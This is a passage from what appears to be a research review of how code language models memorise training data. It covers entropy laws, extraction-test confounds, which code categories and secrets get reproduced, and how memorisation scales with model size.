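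They then pooled all the continuations that had the same edit distance and calculated one entropy for each pool. For OLMo-2-7B, the pools lay close to a straight line:

entropy = 3.72 + 0.142 × edit distance

The correlation was 0.945, while for OLMo-1B it was 0.972 and the line was flatter. The text that the models reproduced closely therefore drew on a narrower range of tokens than the text they got wrong. In both models, however, the pool of exact matches lay well off the line, and most extraction tests count exact matches.

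A correlation this high can mislead, because it describes about 50 pools rather than 300,000 sequences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict whether a model will memorise a particular snippet. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) goes further, summarising the law as showing that "simpler, lower-entropy data is more easily memorized".

Some of the original slope probably came from small pools. Close matches are much rarer than poor ones, so their pools are smaller, and small pools tend to have lower entropy. Twenty continuations contain 1,000 tokens, so their entropy cannot exceed 10 bits however varied they are, while the pools at the far end of the line reach about 11. In the final version of the paper, *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the fit became unstable with fewer than about 1,500 sequences. When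 Huang and colleagues merged the distances into five broad bands, entropy still rose steadily, but only from about 10 to 11.4 bits.

The final version also measured compressibility with zlib, which uses the same compression algorithm as gzip. For single sequences, the zlib compression rate correlated with edit distance at around 0.6, about as well as the entropy calculation did. Text that compressed better was therefore somewhat easier to reproduce, which agrees with Catal and colleagues. For pooled text, the correlation with zlib was −0.26, so the law depends on a particular way of measuring entropy.

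Huang and colleagues also sorted the OLMo-1B sequences into 16 topics. The relationship held for software configuration (correlation 0.91) and command scripts (0.87). But the line for scripts was nearly flat, with entropy rising by only about 1 bit between an exact match and a complete miss.

Experiments with random strings seem to contradict the law. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models trained on strings of random letters drawn from alphabets of 2 to 26 letters. The models did better on low-entropy strings at first, when they could only guess, but then memorised them more slowly than high-entropy strings. The same happened when every string used 26 letters and the experimenters lowered entropy by making "a" more common.

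Álvarez Lucendo takes this conflict as a sign that entropy is only part of the explanation. In his experiments, models memorised random token sequences faster than natural language. He argues that speed depends on how easily the prompt distinguishes one training sequence from the others. Many ordinary sentences begin alike, so they are harder to distinguish than random strings, which soon become unique. Tests on artificial data supported this, but altering the prompts in natural-language text had no detectable effect.

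Both results can be right. Huang and colleagues measured how closely a model's output matched the original after ordinary training, so correct guesses counted the same as memorised text. The experiments with random strings separated guessing from the learning that followed. Low-entropy text can be easier to reproduce after a few exposures but take longer to learn perfectly.

### Prediction or memory

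This distinction leads to the main objection to the claim about simple code. It can be set out in five steps:

1. An extraction test counts a snippet as memorised if the model reproduces its suffix.
2. A good model can reproduce some predictable suffixes without having trained on the snippet.
3. The test therefore counts some snippets that the model has not memorised.
4. These mistakes are more common among simple snippets than among complex ones.
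5. So simple snippets would appear to be memorised more often even if entropy had no effect on memory.

The first step is true by definition, and there is good evidence for the second. Morris and colleagues point out that a model able to do arithmetic can answer a sum it has never seen. They also trained models on deduplicated sets of 64-token sequences of web text, then prompted them with the first 32 tokens of each sequence. With very small training sets, the models could reproduce every sequence. As the sets grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. At that point, all the successful extractions could be attributed to prediction. This result does not carry over to heavily repeated code, because the training sets contained no duplicates.

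The fourth step matters most, and the results of Huang and colleagues support it. They ran their method on about 2,000 test questions published after OLMo-2-7B's training data was collected. The pools again formed a line, with a correlation of 0.965, although the model could not have memorised any of the answers. In one close match, it produced rows of zeros after a table that contained mostly zeros. For Pythia, the lines for Wikipedia text inside and outside the training data were almost identical. The lines for web pages differed clearly, so training does sometimes affect the line. But low-entropy text tends to be reproduced more closely even without memorisation.

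We also cannot use a model's confidence to tell whether memorised sentences were easy to predict from the start or became easy through training. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models are less uncertain about their next token when they reproduce memorised sentences, but we would expect this in either case.

The best evidence that guessing does not fully explain the link between simplicity and memorisation comes from the filter that Catal and colleagues applied against the original models. The filter should have removed mostly simple snippets, so if guessing explained the whole link, filtering should have weakened it greatly. The odds ratios were still well below 1 after filtering.

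The filter leaves some room for guessing, however, because random sampling lets some guessable snippets through. If a suffix has a surprisal of 4 bits both before and after fine-tuning, the chance of this error is about 20%. At 40 bits it almost never happens. The mistakes that get past the filter are therefore concentrated among simple snippets, which is the pattern the study reports. (These figures ignore the temperature and top-p settings, which change the surprisal of each token.)

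Fine-tuning can also make a model better at predicting code it has not memorised. The dataset came from only 25 repositories, each with its own naming conventions, helper functions and testing style. A model that has learned these patterns can complete new files from the same repositories more accurately. It could then reproduce a training snippet that it failed to reproduce before fine-tuning, without retaining anything specific to that snippet.

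Catal and colleagues kept a fifth of the data out of training, which would be a suitable control for this. Running the same test and filter on it would show how often fine-tuned models newly reproduce code they were not trained on. Subtracting that rate, separately for simple and complex snippets, would largely answer the objection.

Catal and colleagues also found indirect evidence when they repeated the fine-tuning with differential privacy, which limits how much each training example can change the model and adds random noise to the updates. Even at the weakest of three privacy settings, the memorisation rate fell by about 100% for import statements but only about 20% for control flow, such as loops and conditions.

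The drop suggests that the models reproduced import statements, which are among the simplest code, because of what they had learned in fine-tuning. It does not prove that they had memorised particular snippets, because the noise would also have kept them from learning a project's general conventions. The control-flow matches look more like guesses, because most were inexact and they largely survived a method designed to suppress memorisation. Both percentages may be imprecise, since the number of memorised snippets in each category may be small.

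Simple code is probably easier to memorise as well as easier to guess. The mechanism gives a good reason to expect this, and Catal and colleagues found the effect after removing the most obvious guesses. But their odds ratios combine memorisation with guessing, and the available data cannot separate the two. The counterfactual rates measured by Meeus and colleagues are a better starting point, although the rates were not broken down by entropy.

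### Why some tests discount repetitive text

Researchers who look for memorised text in a model's output often treat compressibility in the opposite way. They regard simple text as weak evidence of memorisation and rank it lower. Yang and colleagues tried this with CodeParrot, using two quantities. One was perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token and is low when the model finds a text predictable. The other was the size of the text in bits after compression with zlib. They ranked outputs by

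log(perplexity) / zlib size

where a lower value is more suspicious. Take two outputs with an average surprisal of 0.05 bits per token. One is a long row of zeros that zlib reduces to 200 bits, and the other is a passage of prose that it reduces to 2,400 bits. Their scores are 0.00025 and 0.00002, so the prose ranks as much more suspicious. The model found it just as easy as the zeros, even though it contains far more that a newcomer would have to guess.

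This is compatible with the finding that models reproduce simple code more often. Catal and colleagues asked which training snippets a model is likely to reproduce, while Yang and colleagues asked which outputs are likely to come from the training data. For the second question, a model's high confidence in an output is stronger evidence of memorisation when the text is complex.

The correction did not remove the text that Yang and colleagues considered trivial. Outputs with licences still tended to rank high, as they did by perplexity alone. This is because gzip entropy reflects repetition within a text, but not whether the same text appears in thousands of other files. A licence therefore has fairly high entropy under zlib but very low surprisal under CodeParrot, and the score ranks outputs with that combination high.

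Yang and colleagues got better results by comparing CodeParrot with its smaller version, dividing the larger model's log-perplexity by the smaller model's. A common licence has low perplexity under both models, so it does not rank highly. A function with low perplexity under only the larger model moves up the list. This score favoured code logic over licences. Among the top-ranked outputs with matches on GitHub, about 90% involved code logic for InCoder and 65% for StarCoder. The smaller model acts as a compressor already fitted to common text, though an imperfect one because it has also memorised part of the same training data.

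### Reproducing text and storing bits

Morris and colleagues take this comparison further and measure how much information a model holds about a text. Let S_ref be the total surprisal of the text for a reference model that represents general knowledge, and S_test the total for the model under test. Then

stored bits = S_ref − min(S_test, S_ref)

If the tested model does no better than the reference, the result is zero. Otherwise, it is the number of bits the tested model saves. Morris and colleagues attribute this saving to information about that specific text and call it unintended memorisation. They use the measure mainly to estimate how much a model can hold in total.

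The number of stored bits can be very different from the chance of reproduction, as these invented figures show:

| Suffix | S_ref | S_test | Chance of exact reproduction | Stored bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine getter | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Unusual function | 60 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 59 |
| Random key, fully learned | 160 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 159 |
| Random key, half learned | 160 bits | 80 bits | Practically none | 80 |

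An extraction test would give the same result for the first three suffixes, although the model holds far more information about the key than about the getter. It would miss the half-learned key, even though the model has stored 80 times as many bits about that key as about the getter. The half-learned key would also be much easier to guess than a fresh one, because half of the uncertainty is gone.

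The link between simplicity and memorisation may even reverse when memorisation is measured in bits. Álvarez Lucendo reports that Morris and colleagues found a strong correlation between stored information and rare words. They scored each text by TF-IDF, which is high when a text uses words that are uncommon elsewhere. The text with the highest score, a sequence of Japanese words, ranked third for memorisation among 260,000 training samples, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token.

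Part of this follows from how stored bits are defined. A model cannot store more bits about a text than the reference model needs to encode it, so a simple text can never score high. The measure also depends on the reference model's training data. If that data includes the MIT licence, the tested model's stored bits for the licence are close to zero. If not, they could be in the hundreds.

The claim that models memorise low-entropy code most is therefore about how often they reproduce it. None of the six main studies of code measured stored bits, so we do not know which code takes up most of a model's memory. For password leaks, the number of stored bits matters more than the number of matches, because a leaked secret helps an attacker only if it was hard to guess.

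## Which kinds of code are memorised, and the exception of data tables

Licences and import statements fit the claim that models memorise frequent, predictable code most, but data tables fit it less easily. A table of country codes or calibration constants seems to hold more information per line than an ordinary loop, yet models generally reproduce such tables more often than ordinary logic. Researchers use the term "data carriers" for dictionaries, tables of constants and other code that mainly holds data.

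### Rates by category

Salerno et al. and Al-Kaswan et al. sorted their test spans by hand into the same five categories. Because the categories differ greatly in size, we compare the share of spans a model reproduced in each one. CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced three times as many spans of code logic as of data carriers, but the test contained five times as many, so the model reproduced a larger share of the data carriers.

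| Category | StarCoder2-15B (Java) | CodeGen-350M-Mono (Python) | CodeGen-16B-Mono (Python) | CodeParrot (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data carriers | 133 of 164 (81%) | 51 of 135 (38%) | 93 of 135 (69%) | 43 of 135 (32%) |
| Licences | 94 of 124 (76%) | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Code logic | 136 of 388 (35%) | 43 of 679 (6%) | 296 of 679 (44%) | 210 of 679 (31%) |
| Documentation | 52 of 173 (30%) | 3 of 86 (3%) | 38 of 86 (44%) | 26 of 86 (30%) |
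| Test code | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2 of 87 (2%) | 37 of 87 (43%) | 27 of 87 (31%) |

(Al-Kaswan and colleagues label their figures as percentages, but for each model they add up to the number of spans it reproduced, so they must be counts.)

For StarCoder2-15B, the 46-point gap between data carriers and code logic is far too large to be due to chance. The 5-point gap between data carriers and licences could be, and the order is reversed in the 7-billion-parameter version, which reproduced 68% of data carriers and 71% of licences. Data carriers and licences together make up 32% of the spans but 54% of those the largest model reproduced. Without them, its overall rate would fall from 47% to 31%, so a test's mix of categories can change its result considerably.

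The Python test is weak evidence about licences because it has only 13 of them. CodeGen-6B-Mono reproduced nine and the larger CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced seven, which shows how much the figure can vary by chance. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that models memorise licences at a higher rate than ordinary code, but the 124 licence spans in the Java test are much stronger evidence for this than their own 13.

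The choice of spans strongly affects the rates, as the results for test code show. StarCoder2-15B reproduced 8% of test code and CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced 43%. The Python test contains only spans that CodeGen-2B-Mono could complete from a longer prompt, so it excludes test code that was hard to complete.

The labels are also approximate. Both studies labelled a span with two purposes by the one that took up more of it, but the model has to write only the last 50 tokens. A 300-token Java span could count as a licence even if those 50 tokens are import statements. The two people who labelled the Java spans were fairly consistent, with a kappa score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Salerno and colleagues discarded the 101 spans on which the two labellers disagreed.

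### How the prompt changes the mix

Yang and colleagues also found that licences and imports were the most common kinds of memorised content, but their figures describe the model's output. They generated text from CodeParrot in four ways, randomly sampled 381 memorised fragments from each set of outputs, and recorded what the fragments contained. One fragment could belong to several categories.

| Content of the fragment | No prompt | Prompted with frequent memorised text | High temperature at the start | Prompted with a function's first line |
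|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or copyright notice | 216 | 150 | 288 | 222 |
| Import statements | 129 | 211 | 80 | 112 |
| Method calls | 25 | 30 | 4 | 60 |
| Conditional statements | 14 | 10 | 4 | 33 |
| Exception handling | 9 | 11 | 4 | 32 |
| Configuration | 38 | 23 | 25 | 52 |

With no prompt, 57% of the fragments contained a licence or copyright notice. Yang and colleagues attribute this to many files sharing the same notice, and to its usual position at the top of the file, where a model without a prompt starts writing. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues first tried generating code without training prefixes, most of what they extracted also came from the beginning of files.

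The prompt can make the model generate text from further down a file. The prompts for the second column were frequently memorised text, which consisted of licences. The model continued with what normally follows a licence, so import statements rose from 129 to 211. When the prompt was the first line of a function, which is closer to how programmers use a completion tool, the model produced over twice as many fragments with method calls or conditions and more than three times as many with exception handling. For the third column, Yang and colleagues set the temperature to 20 for the first token and lowered it by one with each further token until it reached 1. They expected more varied output, but licences rose to 288. They suggest that code logic is harder to memorise, so with the added randomness the model stopped reproducing it but still reproduced licences.

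Yang and colleagues also report that 239 of the 381 fragments in the first column contained code logic. That number equals the sum of the subcategory counts, so it probably counts a fragment with both imports and a class definition twice. The subcategory counts are safer to use. None of the subcategories corresponds to data carriers, so the study cannot show whether CodeParrot memorises data tables more readily than other code.

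### Licences and control flow after fine-tuning

Catal and colleagues measured how often six models memorised each category of snippet during fine-tuning, and licences had by far the highest rate in all six. But licences made up only 0.7% of the 3,000 snippets, or about 21, so each one changes the rate by nearly 5 percentage points. If a model reproduced half of them, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. The real sample is probably smaller, because the study filtered out code the models already knew, which likely removed standard licences. The remaining ones may be mostly copyright notices specific to a few of the 25 repositories.

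The same caution applies to the effect of differential privacy, which reduced the memorisation of licences by about 70% at its weakest setting. With so few snippets, this could mean that the number memorised fell from ten to three.

Without differential privacy, import statements were by far the most memorised type of code statement. Catal and colleagues rank control flow, such as loops and conditions, second and give a figure of 25.2%, which is also exactly control flow's share of the code snippets in their benchmark. The most likely explanation is that they repeated the benchmark share by mistake, in which case the figure doesn't measure memorisation. If it is instead control flow's share of all memorised code, then models memorise control flow at the same rate as code in general. If it is a true memorisation rate, models reproduced about 110 of some 430 control-flow snippets, which fits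 poorly with the paper's description of the rates as low.

The ranking may be right even if the number is wrong. But Catal and colleagues use this result to warn that models could memorise a company's business logic. The evidence for that is weak, because the matches are mostly inexact and the similarity measure is lenient.

The benchmark has a category for data structures such as JSON and XML, which makes up 18.4% of the snippets. Licences are the most memorised category in every model, so data structures come second at best. This result is only loosely comparable with the earlier studies, because a constant declared in Python code might count as a declaration in this benchmark and as a data carrier in those studies.

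### Why models reproduce data carriers so often

Neither Salerno nor Al-Kaswan and their colleagues measured the entropy of the spans in each category, so the idea that data carriers are rich in information is an assumption. It holds for some tables better than for others. Consider this one:

```python
COUNTRIES = [
    {"code": "AD", "name": "Andorra", "phone": "376"},
    {"code": "AE", "name": "United Arab Emirates", "phone": "971"},
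    {"code": "AF", "name": "Afghanistan", "phone": "93"},
```

Most of the tokens in each row are brackets, quotation marks and key names, which a model can copy from the row above. The codes run in alphabetical order, each code largely determines the name, and the dialling prefixes appear in many other places. A good model could write the next row without training on this file. Gzip would also compress the table well, because the same keys recur in every row. The table is simple by the measure Catal and colleagues used, so it is no exception to their finding.

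Some tables are even easier to reproduce because a model could complete them from context alone. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of such strings that a model reproduces perfectly, including a list of consecutive dates in July 2014. In an extraction test, this list would count as a memorised data carrier.

A table of calibration constants for a particular sensor is different, because no rule predicts the next value. Al-Kaswan and colleagues base their explanation on such tables, suggesting that data carriers are so dense in information that models cannot generalise from them and memorise them instead. This is a good reason to attribute an exact match on such a table to memorisation, but it doesn't explain why matches should be more frequent, since a model that cannot predict a value could also get it wrong. The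 explanation also fits poorly with the results for small models. If data carriers took more capacity to store, the smallest models should do relatively badly on them, yet CodeGen-350M-Mono reproduced data carriers at six times the rate of code logic.

A better version of the argument uses the link that Álvarez Lucendo proposes between how quickly a sequence is memorised and how easily the context identifies it. A few unusual constants are enough to identify a table, and every copy of the table continues the same way. By contrast, a line such as `for item in items:` occurs in thousands of files that continue differently, so training on one of them partly undoes training on another. A table of arbitrary values could therefore be easier to memorise than a routine loop, even though it is much harder to guess.

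Duplication is another likely cause. Programmers often adapt logic when they copy it, but they have good reason to copy a table exactly, because changing one value would make it wrong. The Java test required more than three duplicates but set no upper limit, so a function with four copies and a character-encoding table with 4,000 would both qualify. Neither study reports the number of copies by category, so we do not know how much of the gap would remain between tables and functions with the same number of copies.

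The results for CodeParrot suggest that the gap between data carriers and code logic depends heavily on the training data. CodeParrot reproduced 32% of data carriers and 31% of code logic, while CodeGen-2B-Mono, tested on the same spans, reproduced 64% and 26%. CodeGen2-7B reproduced 53% of data carriers but only 6% of code logic. CodeParrot trained only on Python, while both CodeGen families also trained on other languages. A table of values looks much the same in JSON, JavaScript and Python, so training on many languages may include extra copies of a table but not of a Python function. CodeParrot's developers also removed exact duplicate files and files marked as automatically generated, which may have contained many of the tables.

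This evidence is only suggestive. CodeParrot's smaller version trained on the same data and did have a gap between data carriers (20%) and code logic (8%), so the training data cannot be the whole explanation. Some tables are probably just easy for a small model to continue.

How the test set was chosen explains part of the gap in the Python results. It contained only spans that CodeGen-2B-Mono could already complete, so the model's scores of 64% for data carriers and 26% for code logic are the shares it could still complete with half the original prompt. Code logic often depends on names and arguments introduced several lines earlier, while one row of a table may be enough to continue it. For this model, the gap measures how much more code logic depends on earlier context than data carriers do.

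Selection by a model cannot explain the Java results, because Salerno and colleagues chose spans by duplication alone and still found a 46-point gap. Duplication and regular layout probably account for most of the gap, and how easily a table can be identified from its values probably accounts for some of it. Researchers could test this by comparing tables and functions with the same number of copies, scoring only the values in each table, and running the same test on a reference model that was not trained on them. If the tested model reproduced arbitrary values much more often than the reference model did, the tables would be a real exception to the claim about low-entropy code.

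The answer affects what developers should do about memorisation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest developers could leave categories such as dictionaries out of the training data. If most of the reproduced tables are lists of dates and countries, this would remove a lot of harmless text and offer little extra protection. Salerno and colleagues found that data carriers survive fine-tuning better than other categories, so the tables that do hold sensitive values deserve attention.

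### Secrets: the extreme case

Access keys and passwords are often random. A random key of 20 letters and digits contains about 119 bits of information, so the chance of guessing it is roughly 1 in 10^36. If a code completion tool outputs a random key that also exists in a public repository, coincidence is practically ruled out. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), a study of commercial code completion tools, relies on this reasoning.

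Models sometimes reproduce such keys, so they do not memorise only low-entropy text. In 20,000 outputs that CodeParrot generated without a prompt, Yang and colleagues found 25 keys, 25 IP addresses and 914 email addresses that also occur in its training data. Email addresses are probably more common because programmers put them in file headers, which are often copied. We cannot convert these counts to rates because we do not know how many keys the training data contained.

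Another example comes from StarCoder, whose developers had replaced email addresses before training. One output was a comment listing four cryptocurrency addresses, which matched a file on GitHub exactly except for a substituted email address. The filter had replaced the email address as intended, but the model had memorised the equally random cryptocurrency addresses beside it.

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, examined how token probabilities changed as StarCoder2-15B generated keys. They classed a key as real if the service still accepted it, or if it appeared in a GitHub search and was not just a usage example, and as invented otherwise. In real keys, the first few tokens had fairly low probabilities, but later probabilities rose quickly. By the tenth token, all 100 real keys of one common type had probabilities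 above 90%. In invented keys, the probabilities at that point were spread widely between 0 and 90%.

The model can therefore predict the rest of a memorised key almost perfectly once the opening characters have identified it. The explanation given for data tables is similar, in that a few unusual values are enough to identify the others.

Nie and colleagues also found that the keys a model invents are often repetitive, which lowers their entropy. Among outputs that look like keys, a varied string is therefore more likely to be memorised than a repetitive one. This is the reverse of the pattern for ordinary code, because models often produce repetitive keys when they have no memorised key to reproduce.

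Repetition can apparently make even a random string, such as a key, easy for a model to reproduce. The memorised keys in these studies were not necessarily rare. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* reports two valid keys, both of which were examples published in documentation. The keys that Al-Kaswan and colleagues found were easy to locate with a search engine. Nie and colleagues extracted few real keys of one type, although that type is very common on GitHub, and suggest that the models had mainly memorised widely shared examples.

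The methods may exaggerate this pattern, however. If someone had revoked a key and deleted it from GitHub, Nie and colleagues would have classed it as invented even if the model had memorised it. A key copied into many repositories is much more likely to still be there. The studies therefore give no reliable memorisation rate for keys that occur only once in the training data, the case that would worry most companies.

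The *Entropy-Memorization Law* paper found unexpectedly low entropy in random-looking strings that models had memorised. This does not necessarily mean that the low-entropy claim applies to secrets, because the paper measured entropy over pools of texts. A tokeniser splits random strings into short fragments, so a pool of them may draw on fewer distinct tokens than ordinary text does, even when each string is practically impossible to guess.

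Low entropy helps predict which ordinary code a model will memorise, but models can also memorise high-entropy text. A more accurate rule would combine how surprising a text is to the model before training, how often the model then trains on it, and how clearly the prompt identifies it. By this rule, a licence is easy to recall because it is common, a list of dates because it is predictable, and a widely copied key because the model has trained on many copies and a few characters are enough to identify it. A developer who used gzip entropy to decide which code was at risk would catch many licences and routine tables but could miss the key.

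## How memorisation grows with model size

In each family of code models compared below, the largest version reproduces more of its pre-training code than the smallest, but the size of the increase varies widely. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the memorisation rate rises by about 22 percentage points in one family and 4 in another, so model size alone is not enough to predict the rate.

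### Results within model families

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family comes closest to changing only the number of parameters. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran their Python test on four families, and Salerno and colleagues ran their Java test on StarCoder2. The StarCoder2 results reported here use 100-token prompts.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Exact match rate | Points gained per tenfold increase | Odds multiplied by, per tenfold increase |
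|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono | 0.36, 2.8, 7.1, 16 | 10.1%, 30.3%, 38.2%, 47.1% | 22 | 3.5 |
| CodeParrot | 0.11, 1.5 | 8.8%, 31.4% | 20 | 3.9 |
| CodeGen-Multi | 0.36, 2.8, 7.1, 16 | 10.0%, 20.4%, 25.8%, 29.7% | 12 | 2.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 3, 7, 15 | 38.9%, 39.5%, 45.5% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CodeGen2 | 1.0, 3.6, 6.9 | 8.2%, 10.6%, 11.6% | 4 | 1.6 |

Model size predicts memorisation much less well when the models come from different families. CodeParrot, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced slightly more of the Python test than CodeGen-Multi, with 16 billion.

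The gap between the two CodeParrot models is smaller when they generate text without a prompt. In 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens each, Yang and colleagues found 23,574 distinct clones from the smaller model and 40,125 from the larger, or 1.7 times as many. In the extraction test, the larger model reproduced 3.6 times as many spans as the smaller one. The difference is probably because unprompted output consists largely of licences and import statements, which even a small model has memorised. The larger model's longest clone was 60 lines, compared with 45 for the smaller model.

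Catal and colleagues compared two sizes in each of three model families after fine-tuning: CodeLlama-Python with 7 and 13 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion, and the two middle sizes of CodeGen-Mono. They conclude that memorisation increases with model size. They report odds ratios for frequency and entropy but no statistical test for size. With only three pairs, the larger model would memorise more in every pair one time in eight even if size made no difference.

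Their fine-tuning method also makes the effect of model size harder to interpret. With LoRA at a fixed rank, doubling the width of a square weight matrix quadruples its weights but only doubles the number of trainable parameters, so the trainable part grew more slowly than the model. There is little other research to compare this with. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes the literature on how verbatim memorisation scales in fine-tuned models as relatively poor. Salerno and colleagues report that smaller models gain more from fine-tuning data than larger ones.

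### The log-linear relation

Researchers usually describe the effect of size as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points:

rate = a + b × log10(number of parameters)

The slope b follows from any two models in a family. For the smallest and largest CodeGen-Mono, it is

b = (47.1 − 10.1) / log10(16,032 / 357) = 37.0 / 1.65 = 22.4

where 16,032 and 357 are the models' sizes in millions of parameters. Each doubling adds about 30% of b, or 6.7 points. Equal additions of parameters therefore matter less and less. Going from 0.36 to 2.8 billion parameters raised the rate by 20 points, while the much larger step from 7.1 to 16 billion raised it by 9.

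Both CodeGen families with four sizes fit this pattern fairly well. Between neighbouring sizes, the slope is 23, 19 and 25 points per tenfold increase in parameters for CodeGen-Mono, and 12, 13 and 11 for CodeGen-Multi. StarCoder2 fits badly, because its rate rose by only 0.6 points from 3 to 7 billion parameters but by 6.0 from 7 to 15 billion. Salerno and colleagues say that their results support a log-linear relation, but StarCoder2 is weak support for one, with only three sizes and nearly all the gain in one step. They also cite the developers' remark that the 7-billion-parameter version performs poorly for its size, for no clear reason. If that model is an anomaly, StarCoder2's 9-point slope depends on only the other two models.

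The strongest evidence for a log-linear relation comes from models trained on a mix of text and code. Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and found that memorisation rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. A log-linear fit explained 99.8% of the variation between the models.

No such line can continue indefinitely, because a memorisation rate cannot exceed 100%. The CodeGen-Mono line would reach 100% at about 3.7 trillion parameters and zero at about 130 million, although the smaller CodeParrot model scored 8.8% with only 111 million. The relation summarises the sizes tested and probably bends outside that range.

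### Why the slopes differ

Model families gain different numbers of percentage points with size partly because they start at different levels. CodeGen2 started at 8% of spans reproduced and gained 4 points per tenfold increase in model size, while StarCoder2 started at 39% and gained 9. In both families, a tenfold increase multiplies the odds of reproducing a span by about 1.5. CodeGen-Mono rises more steeply than either, in both points and odds.

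Repeated exposure to Python helps to explain the slope of CodeGen-Mono. Each Mono model is the Multi model of the same size after a final round of training on Python, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that it may have trained on the same file three times, once at each stage of its training. The gap between the two families widens steadily with size:

| Approximate size | CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-Mono | Difference |
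|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 10.0% | 10.1% | 0.1 points |
| 2.8 billion | 20.4% | 30.3% | 9.9 points |
| 7 billion | 25.8% | 38.2% | 12.4 points |
| 16 billion | 29.7% | 47.1% | 17.4 points |

The final round of Python training added almost nothing to the smallest model's score and 17 points to the largest model's. The test spans were selected using a Mono model, so the test favours the Mono family. But that model had 2.8 billion parameters, so selection alone does not readily explain why the gain keeps growing in larger models.

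CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced 174 more spans than CodeGen-16B-Multi, of which 135 were code logic, 20 documentation and 19 test code. The two models reproduced nearly the same number of data carriers, 93 and 92. More Python training apparently had little effect on how many tables the model reproduced, since tables look much the same in any language. It did increase how much Python logic the model reproduced, but the model may have memorised more or just become better at writing Python.

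The slope depends on the model family, its training data and the test. Even for the same models, the choice of sample can change it. On Carlini and colleagues' random sample of training data, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the end of 7% of 1,000-token sequences and the smallest reproduced 4%. That is a rise of less than 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, compared with 19 in the sample that over-represents repeated text. The OPT family shows a similar upward trend on the same kind of text, but at far lower rates.

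### What a larger model adds

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that larger models reproduced most of the code that smaller ones did, and more. CodeGen-350M-Mono reproduced 101 spans. CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced about 94 of these (93%) and roughly 377 others, so the shared spans made up only 20% of its total. If the two sets were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of 47% of the smaller model's spans, matching the larger model's overall rate. In the CodeParrot pair, the larger model similarly reproduced 86% of the smaller model's spans.

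The filter makes this nesting look somewhat more complete than it is. Because CodeGen-2B-Mono selected the spans, the test leaves out any that the 350-million-parameter model had memorised and the 2.8-billion-parameter model had not. However, Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite a similar result for ordinary text from Biderman and colleagues, who found that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 94% of the sequences memorised by the 70-million-parameter one. These shared sequences made up 19% of the larger model's total.

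A developer could use a small model to identify some risky code with little compute, because a larger model trained on the same data will probably reproduce whatever the small one does. But the small model would miss about four-fifths of what the large one reproduces, so finding no memorised code in the small model is only weak evidence that the large one has none.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested 13 CodeGen and CodeParrot models on 1,000 spans. Of these, 73 were reproduced by 12 of the 13 models, and about 400 by none. The additional spans that larger models reproduce are mainly code logic, which rose from 43% of matches for the smallest CodeGen-Mono model to 63% for the largest.

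Carlini and colleagues prompted models of different sizes with the beginning of a Linux kernel function that registers a template for encryption routines. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model continued exactly as the original does, taking a lock and then searching the list of templates for a duplicate. The smaller models' attempts look like kernel code but differ from the original. The 2.7-billion-parameter model also searched for a duplicate, but it skipped the lock and used the list of algorithms instead. The 1.3-billion-parameter model allocated memory for a new object, and the smallest redeclared the function's own argument, which is an error in C.

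### More capacity

The simplest explanation is that larger models can store more information. Morris and colleagues measured this by training models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. As they enlarged the training set, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

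At 3.6 bits per parameter, StarCoder2-15B could hold about 54 billion bits. Spread evenly over the roughly 900 billion tokens in its training collection, that is 0.06 bits per token, or 3 bits for a 50-token suffix. The 3-billion-parameter version could hold only 0.6 bits per suffix. Neither is enough to memorise ordinary code throughout the collection. In the earlier example, a suffix with 10 bits of surprisal needed 9 bits of improvement to reach a 50% chance of being reproduced. A model can therefore memorise only a small part of its data in full, and repetition helps determine which part. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from Morris and colleagues' table of capacities, which covers models with fewer than 7 million parameters.

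Capacity grows in proportion to model size, whereas measured recall grows with the logarithm of size. The two can be reconciled with results from Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained models of different sizes on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences. The kth most common sequence appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k, a pattern called Zipf's law. The models memorised the sequences roughly in order of frequency, and the number memorised was proportional to the number of parameters.

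Suppose that code behaves in the same way:

1. The snippet ranked k has C/k copies, where C is the number of copies of the most common one.
2. A model memorises snippets in order until it is full, at rank M. It therefore reproduces every snippet with at least C/M copies.
3. M is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large reproduces snippets with as few as a tenth as many copies.
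4. If the test contains equal numbers of snippets from bands such as 10 to 100 copies and 100 to 1,000 copies, each tenfold increase in size adds one whole band to what the model reproduces.

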